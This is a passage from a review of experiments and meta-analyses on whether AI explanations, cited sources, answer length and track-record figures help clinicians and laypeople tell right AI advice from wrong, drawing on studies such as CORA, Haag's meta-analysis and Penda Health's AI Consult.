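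To test whether expertise protects people from a persuasive rationale, researchers would need to give laypeople, students and specialists the same cases. Each group would need to be able to get at least half the cases right without advice, and the advice would need to be wrong often enough for each group to make several hundred decisions after receiving incorrect advice.

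## Studies of cited sources, answer length and reliability information

A doctor who doubts a model's rationale may want something other than the model's own argument to check it against. Some systems cite documents with their answers, and others could show how often the model has been right about similar patients. Chanda and colleagues tested how cited documents affect physicians, but most of the other evidence comes from members of the public working on non-medical questions.

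### Physicians who saw cited sources

CORA, the system that Chanda and colleagues built, answers questions about skin disease. It searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough information and, if not, searches again up to twice. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then answers from the ten most relevant passages and lists the ones it used.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries took part, most with at least four years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the names of the guidelines and textbook hidden. They marked whether each passage supported the answer, then kept or changed their own.

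Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to fill in the same table as for the invented experiment with 200 patients:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
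| Total | | 736 | 608 |

RAIR, the share of wrong first answers that physicians corrected when CORA was right, is 110/171, or 64.3%. RSR, the share of right first answers that they kept when CORA was wrong, is 31/48, or 64.6%. If physicians had adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of disagreements regardless of who was right, RSR would have been about 36%. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. But CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so they would have been right more often if they had always copied its answers.

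Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which was fewer than half of the original set. This selection somewhat favoured the system. On those questions, searching raised Llama-4's own accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so if the passages helped much in this study, they did so mainly through their effect on the physicians.

### When a source seemed to support the answer

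Physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they had marked at least one passage as supportive:

| | Supportive passage | No supportive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is worrying because when CORA was wrong and a passage seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the support a reader sees in a source does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

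In both rows, physicians changed their answers more often when they saw support. The 92% is not clear evidence of good judgment, because the physicians who resisted wrong advice also rejected two-thirds of the right advice.

A supportive passage was a reasonable ground for switching to CORA's answer. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, physicians found a supportive passage in 71% of cases when CORA was right (121 of 171) and in 48% when it was wrong (23 of 48). Finding one should therefore raise a physician's confidence in CORA, though not by much. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with a supportive passage, but even without one it was right in 50 of 75.

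Physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times, and 17 times they abandoned their own right answer for a wrong one, either CORA's or another. They therefore lost more right answers by distrusting CORA than by trusting it. The 17 errors could still do harm, but teaching physicians to distrust cited sources would probably lower their accuracy, at least with a system as good as CORA.

### Why the split shows only an association

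The figures do not establish that supportive passages caused physicians to defer to CORA. The study did not assign supportive passages at random, and physicians judged whether a passage was supportive only after they had seen CORA's answer.

The pattern in the table could appear even if the passages changed no one's mind. Suppose two physicians read the same passage. One vaguely remembers that CORA's drug is the standard treatment, so she marks the passage as supportive and switches to CORA's answer. The other is sure of her own answer, so she marks the passage as unsupportive and keeps her answer. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating. That may have helped, but people find it hard to set aside their opinion of a conclusion when judging whether a text supports it. The physicians' agreement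 about individual passages was only low to moderate.

The groups that received wrong advice are also small. The 95% interval for RSR runs from 17% to 53% with a supportive passage and from 79% to 100% without one. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

Chanda and colleagues overstate their point when they write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A guideline might recommend a drug for most patients with a disease, while the question concerns a pregnant woman who must not take it. A physician who marked the passage as supportive would have read it correctly but missed that it did not apply to this patient.

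Other evidence makes a causal effect plausible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Physicians may not be much better at noticing poor citations, since *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction with an answer and the objective quality of its citations. However, these results concern trust and satisfaction rather than decisions. To settle the question, Chanda and colleagues propose presenting right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only share their topic, contradicting passages, or no passages.

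### Sources and explanations among general users

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did randomly assign whether answers came with sources, but their participants were members of the public. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictitious AI system called "Theta", which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

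The researchers told GPT-4o which answer to defend, and it then wrote the explanations. The links came from the search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Participants could open the links but were told not to search elsewhere.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
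| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations again made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Taken alone, the 4.6-point drop in accuracy when Theta was wrong is small enough to be chance. Sources raised accuracy by ten points when Theta was wrong and by about six when it was right, although the smaller gain is not statistically significant by itself. Sources without explanations were the only addition tested that clearly helped people resist wrong answers.

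Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's scores by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered them by 8.7 points when it was wrong. These effects would cancel out for a system that is right 57% of the time, and most models that a hospital would consider are more accurate than that. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 65% with sources alone and 69% with sources and an explanation. Including the explanation would therefore make sense for someone who wanted the best average score, but not for someone who cared most about catching errors.

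The low scores in the right-hand column come partly from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one. Doctors usually know more about their patients' illnesses than these participants knew about topics such as the water content of lungs and skin.

Explanations and sources also made participants less likely to want to ask further questions. When Theta was right and gave only its answer, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. This share fell to 28.2% with an explanation and 12.7% with both an explanation and sources. When Theta was wrong, the share fell from 65.3% with only an answer to 25.6% with both. Participants who saw wrong answers with both rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7 on average, although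 only 23.1% of their own answers were right.

### Few people opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, participants usually answered incorrectly even if they had clicked, but they were correct more often after clicking (37.0%) than without clicking (24.2%). When Theta was right, they were correct 81.7% of the time after clicking and 74.8% without clicking. Participants chose whether to click, so these differences may reflect that the more careful ones were better at the task.

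In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They checked sources in about 64% of the cases where sources were available, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People may check more when someone is watching. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every passage before they could continue, so the results describe doctors who at least looked at the evidence, which many doctors in a busy clinic would not do.

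Participants could have caught some of Theta's errors without following a link, because three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught errors that they could see at a glance. Theta's contradictions took a little arithmetic to notice, which most participants apparently didn't do.

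### Longer answers raise confidence

An explanation's length may persuade people regardless of its content. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 US participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia.

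In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. To measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used a statistic called the AUC:

**AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one**

Readers scored an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

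In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and how long its explanation was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The version with no explanation had about nine words, giving only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was short than when there was none, and most confident when it was long. They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no difference.

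Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers attached the three phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence, so a reader who believed "I am sure" would often have been misled. When they selected only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' confidence corresponded more closely to whether the answers were correct, and the AUC improved. This result was simulated from existing responses, but it suggests that a brief, accurate statement of uncertainty can help readers judge an answer more than additional explanation can.

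Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but left the accuracy of their own answers to the exam questions unchanged. They knew too little to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A doctor who learns that a suggestion is doubtful can also examine the patient again or order a test.

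In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, length can't be the whole reason why chain of thought helped, because the ranked lists were slightly longer and helped much less.

### The AI's record on similar cases

A different approach is to tell people how reliable the AI is. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this to designers of clinical decision support. They cite an experiment with 272 participants, who made better decisions when shown the AI's record on similar past cases but not when told its overall accuracy. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical.

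In the original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), US adults recruited online used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI, a conventional statistical model called a random forest, was right 80% of the time. A second model had learned where the first tended to make mistakes and sorted people into groups with similar error rates. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

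Each participant did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned the right answer after every case.

| Shown to participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, which people can't do just by accepting its predictions. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy helped little, perhaps because a single figure for all cases doesn't show which predictions to reject.

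The results give less reason to prefer the record on similar cases than the later article suggests. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well. The record's advantage over stating overall accuracy was 1.9 points, or less than one extra correct case in 40. With about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the groups differ.

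The original results point against another claim by Gurney and colleagues, that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The researchers had chosen four of the AI's eight errors in the scored cases so that the confidence score and the record both looked reassuring. In those four cases, compared with people who saw only the prediction, the odds of following the wrong prediction were 1.9 times as high for people who saw the record and 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence score. The difference between the two displays was not significant, so at most the record may have misled people less than the confidence score did.

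For the other errors, where both displays correctly signalled doubt, the record reduced the odds of following the wrong prediction by about 45% and the confidence score reduced them by about 39%. Both displays also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right. People seem to have used the signals sensibly, so the benefit depended mostly on how often the signals were right.

### What a doctor can check, and how long it takes

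Cited sources, longer explanations and reliability figures help with different parts of a decision:

| Information | What it lets a doctor check | What it leaves open | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passage | Whether a trusted text says what the model claims | Whether it applies to this patient, and whether the model used it | Often a minute or more |
| Longer explanation | Facts in the notes, medical claims she knows, and contradictions | Claims beyond her knowledge, and findings it omits | About half a minute for 115 words, plus any checking |
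| Confidence score | Nothing directly | Whether the score is justified | Seconds |
| Record on similar cases | How often the model has been right about such patients | Whether this patient is an exception | Seconds |

For the breathless woman with a suspected embolism, a doctor could use a cited guideline to confirm that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot. But that is true of every patient who has just had a knee replaced, including those whose breathlessness comes from pneumonia. A doctor who already knows about the risk would learn almost nothing by opening the link. A source would help her more with something she can't remember, such as a drug dose.

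Kim and colleagues provide the best figures on time spent. Tasks took an average of 2.11 minutes when people opened a source and 1.08 minutes when sources were available but people did not open them. If opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, and the AI were right 80% of the time, an extra minute would raise accuracy by about eight points, or one additional right answer for about every 12 minutes of checking. That would be well worth the time for a possible embolism but not for a routine repeat prescription.

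In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.10). How people use the time matters more, and a system can make the useful part of checking quicker. Chanda and colleagues highlighted the relevant sentences and expected physicians to finish all 16 questions in 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each, including the time to answer unaided. UroBot, a urology chatbot described in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), shows previews of the source text alongside its references, so doctors don't have to open a separate document.

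A clinician can read a model's record on similar cases in seconds, but the hospital must first collect enough past suggestions for comparable patients and find out which were right. It must also decide which patients count as comparable. For the breathless woman, that could mean all patients with chest pain or only those who had surgery in the past month, and the model might do well with one group and badly with the other. A narrower group gives a more relevant figure but contains fewer cases. If the model had been right about 16 of 20 such patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%.

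## What pooled analyses of many experiments find

An experiment with 20 or 30 people in each group can easily miss a small effect, or exaggerate it. A meta-analysis combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because their tasks and scales differ, it first converts each result to a common unit:

**standardised effect = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of scores**

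The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If it were ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would mean five more right answers in 100.

Pooled analyses, like single experiments, can show what an explanation adds only by comparing explained advice with unexplained advice. Comparing people who receive explained advice with people who work alone measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

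### About one more right answer in 100

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis compares explained AI with no help, using data from 4,589 participants, and with unexplained AI, using data from 7,706. It covers 33 experiments from 27 articles, all with tasks in which each answer was either right or wrong. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because what they learned under one could affect their scores under the next.

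Two earlier analyses covered the same questions with fewer articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine, and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) included 14.

| Analysis | Articles | Explained AI against no help (95% interval) | Explained AI against unexplained AI (95% interval) |
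|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, people using explained AI would get about five more answers right in 100 than people with no help, and about one more than people using unexplained AI. Chance alone would produce roughly that spread if everyone had a 70% chance of being right on each of 20 cases. With five cases, the spread would double, and the difference of 0.09 standard deviations between explained and unexplained AI would equal nearly two points.

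The three analyses are not independent, since eight of the nine articles in the first also appear in the last. But the estimate changed little even though the number of articles tripled and the definition of an explanation changed. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag allowed confidence scores in the unexplained group.

The average effect is small, but explanations might do considerable harm in some settings and considerable good in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's larger collection looks more uniform. Excluding five unusual results left the average at 0.10 and cut the share of variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%.

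### Weaker experiments report larger gains

Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, or that they dropped participants afterward.

| Risk of bias | Experiments | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
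| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The differences between these groups are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk experiments, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09.

That is a fair conclusion, though the steady rise in the table is less certain than it looks. Haag calls the middle figure significant, but its published interval runs from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. In Haag's 2024 analysis, the middle group had the lowest effect (−0.02), and only the high-risk group stood out (0.38). The "low" label is also generous, because Haag gave it to experiments whose only problem was the lack of a published plan, and without one researchers can choose their analysis after seeing the results.

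### No clear winner among types of explanation

Highlights and other forms of feature attribution had an effect of 0.11 compared with unexplained AI. Similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02. The differences were not significant (p = 0.49), and Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance.

The data are too thin to rank the explanation formats reliably. The interval for counterfactual explanations runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so their effect could be harmful, or could be a benefit larger than the overall average. The order of the formats also changed between the two analyses. In 2024, Haag estimated 0.17 for counterfactual explanations and 0.06 for feature attribution. Neither ranking gives developers a sound basis for choosing a format.

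Haag favors the view that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. Knowing what would have changed the answer could help the breathless woman's doctor decide which finding to recheck. The same kind of explanation might distract someone who has to sort a hundred images into two groups. This view is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

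A hospital may also want to know whether a doctor with AI outperforms both the doctor and the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (a pooled effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

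The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (−0.54). One pair of tasks, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, shows the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
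| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The radiology trial fits the second row because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists who used it.

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. But their analysis is a much weaker test of explanations than Haag's, because it compares separate experiments with and without explanations, which could also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) came from differences between the experiments rather than from chance. With that much variation, an effect as small as 0.09 could easily go undetected.

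### Explanations with feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind that analysis were told the right answers as they worked. Only ten papers included such feedback. When the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

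Someone who finds out after each case whether the AI was right can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany its mistakes. The −0.31 comes from a comparison with the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better, and not with unexplained advice, so it does not mean that explanations did harm.

The evidence for feedback is limited, however. The favourable figure comes from 24 effects in four papers, and no experiment in the 74 papers assigned feedback at random. One of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues, also had the worst result for explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained and unexplained AI. Explanations of wrong advice still misled the Wuhan medical students, even though they learned the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

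Doctors don't always learn whether a model's suggestion was right. If the model suggests a clot and the breathless woman has a scan, her doctor will soon know. But if it suggests a panic attack and the doctor sends her home, the doctor may never hear what happened.

### Reviews of clinicians

Only two of the 27 articles in Haag's analysis used medical tasks. In other articles, participants judged whether mushrooms were edible, whether borrowers would repay their loans or whether strawberries were rotten. In one of the medical articles, people choosing insulin doses relied more on the AI when it gave explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only its predictions. The other covered neurological diagnosis and included the only experiment that recruited people from medicine. Explanations did not consistently help those participants.

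Some reviews cover only clinicians, but they address somewhat different questions. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), for example, is a meta-analysis of randomised trials among health professionals. It covers AI support as a whole, so its results cannot show how much an explanation adds.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* focuses on explanations. Of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four reported no change. These results look much more favourable than Haag's, but counting studies ignores the size of each effect and gives a study of ten doctors the same weight as one of 200. Many of the studies also compared clinicians' accuracy before and after AI help. In one, AI help that included highlighted images raised accuracy in neurosurgical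 diagnosis from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that gain may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, which is the most encouraging result in these reviews. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations might therefore help a hospital identify an error-prone system without helping a doctor identify which of its recommendations are wrong.

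*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* points to a similar risk. Clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of its 57 studies, but three of those 11 still linked reliance on the AI to over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### What reviews of automation bias add

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, though 9,000 of them took part in a single experiment on identifying aeroplanes. Eleven experiments concerned health care. The review describes the results without pooling them. Its main conclusion about explanations is that they can make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias.

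In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with help from an AI, and heat maps improved their accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In another, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and changing the type of explanation did not significantly improve their ability to spot wrong recommendations. In a third, 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants, and very simple explanations were the most misleading when the advice was wrong.

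The review also describes an experiment in which 199 people got advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some saw ordinary explanations, while others had to think first, for example by deciding alone or waiting before the advice appeared. Making people think first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants preferred the explanations.

Romeo and Conti selected only experiments on automation bias or over-reliance, so cases of people following bad advice will make up a larger share of their sample than of research on explanations as a whole. The sample is good evidence that explanations can fail to prevent such errors, but not good evidence of how often they fail.

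### Effects that cancel, and older explanations

The mammography experiment shows how an average can mislead. By the net-effect formula, an explanation that adds five points when the AI's advice is right and subtracts ten when it is wrong would add only half a point with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and a meta-analysis would find almost no effect. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same explanation would add 3.5 points.

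The narrow spread in Haag's results does not rule this out, because gains and losses could cancel within each experiment and leave a similarly small average in all of them. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect of explanations, because most studies did not report such measures or varied too little.

The age of the explanations is an equally serious limitation. Haag included only feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, mostly for predictions by older classifiers, and none of the explanations in Haag's summaries is a rationale written by a language model. Vaccaro and colleagues stopped their search in June 2023, so they could have included little work on such rationales either.

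Rationales may have larger effects, both good and bad, as they did among the laypeople judging moles, because they give reasons for an answer rather than only marking part of the input. The average gains among the medical students and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* hint that rationales help somewhat more than older explanations did, although the physicians judging skin conditions may have done worse with rationales than without them.

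A future meta-analysis could help hospitals more by pooling the effects of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital could then combine the two figures with its own model's error rate and give extra weight to the errors most likely to harm its patients.

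## Trials of whole workflows and records of use in practice

An explanation can only help a doctor who reads it. Most of the experiments so far ensured this by showing a rationale to participants who had one task and enough time. Trials of complete tools, and records of how clinicians use them, provide less evidence of what an explanation adds to the advice, but they can show whether clinicians ask for reasons, check them and act on them during a working day.

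### GPT-4 on request

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points (95% interval −4 to 8) could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher (95% interval 2 to 30) than the physicians who worked without it.

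The physicians with GPT-4 could have asked it for its reasons at any time, so access to good reasoning was not enough to improve their work. The trial can't show why. Some physicians may have read GPT-4's reasoning and rejected it, while others may never have obtained it because they typed a short question instead of the whole case. Inexperience probably played a part. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that 32% of the participants in the first trial had never used generative AI before. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent no longer on each case than those without it (a median of 519 seconds against 565), which suggests that few added a careful reading of its output to their usual work.

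The 16-point gap may exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis, because 12 of the 19 points for each case were for listing findings that supported or opposed each possible diagnosis. A model easily produces such lists, while a physician short of time may leave out findings she noticed and considered.

### Comparing the doctor's reasons with the model's

Everett and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the system each analysed the case. The system then produced a table of possible diagnoses, showing which of them had suggested each one and the evidence for and against it, and invited the physician to discuss it. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other answered alone before seeing it. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

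| Answers | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-opinion group, before seeing the AI | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Second-opinion group, after seeing the AI | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| First-opinion group | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | | 30 | 87% |

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so that group's gain of about seven points includes any improvement from simply reconsidering the case. The first-opinion group's ten-point lead over those same first answers is a fairer measure, because physicians were randomly assigned to start with or without the AI. Even this lead could be too high if physicians in the second-opinion group put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming.

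Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Experience and training could also explain it. Only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, and a facilitator showed every participant how to paste in the full case. The table comparing the two analyses was optional for the first-opinion group, which did at least as well as the group that was meant to see it every time. No group saw the AI's diagnoses without reasons, so the trial can't show how much the reasons contributed.

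Order made no clear difference to the total score. The first-opinion group scored three points higher (−1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also randomised sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals, so the trial had fewer than 70 independent units despite having 70 physicians. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, order had no detectable effect on accuracy.

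Fourteen of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group wrote nothing to the system beyond the case and their own answers, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis. Across the whole group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. At least one physician in the other group checked a stated reason. The system had described a patient as feverish, and the physician pointed out that the case did not say so. The system's reply acknowledged that 99.6 °F is not technically a fever. Physicians can easily catch this kind of error because the temperature is in the notes.

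A less visible problem was that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. Physicians in that group pasted in their own answers with the case, although the system had instructions to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. A physician could therefore have mistaken a repetition of her own diagnoses for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

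In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany often described forming their own view first and then using a language model as a cross-check. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The cross-check is less useful if the trainee tells the model what she thinks.

### What American clinicians ask

Far more clinicians now use such tools than any trial could enrol. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a study, published in JAMA in October, of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with references to the literature. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, the 950,000 clinicians submitted 270 million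 queries, an average of about 280 each.

About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Most experiments on language model rationales have tested diagnosis, so they cover a fairly small part of what clinicians ask. Explanations may help more in practice than in these experiments, because a doctor can often check a treatment recommendation more easily than a diagnosis.

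Clinicians also often asked about problems outside their own specialty. A cardiologist who asks about a rash may know little more about it than the medical students in Wuhan knew about their exam questions. Those students more readily followed advice that came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Studies that test specialists in their own field may therefore overestimate how well doctors check the answers they look up.

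The Harvard researchers studied how many clinicians use OpenEvidence and what for, but the published summary gives no figures on how often they open the references. Each query counts the same whether the doctor reads only the first line of the answer or follows every link. The company could presumably measure how often doctors open the references by counting clicks.

### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

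Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought an infant she was examining had a cold. She then saw an alert on her screen to check his heart because his heart rate was raised. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she would otherwise have sent the child home. The alert's reason was one clause long, she could verify it from the chart, and it made her next step clear.

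The alert came from AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics, built on GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship, provide most of the care there. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record, the model checks it and returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Green needs no response. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

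Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically, but it has to be fast, because Penda found that slow feedback arrived after the officer had already told the patient what would happen next. Penda therefore chose a quick model over slower ones that reason at length. Long rationales would also have been impractical to read. The tool returned about 7.5 responses per visit, and if each had been as long as the 189-word chains of thought in the radiology trial, reading them all would have taken around six minutes of a visit that typically lasted 13 minutes without the tool.

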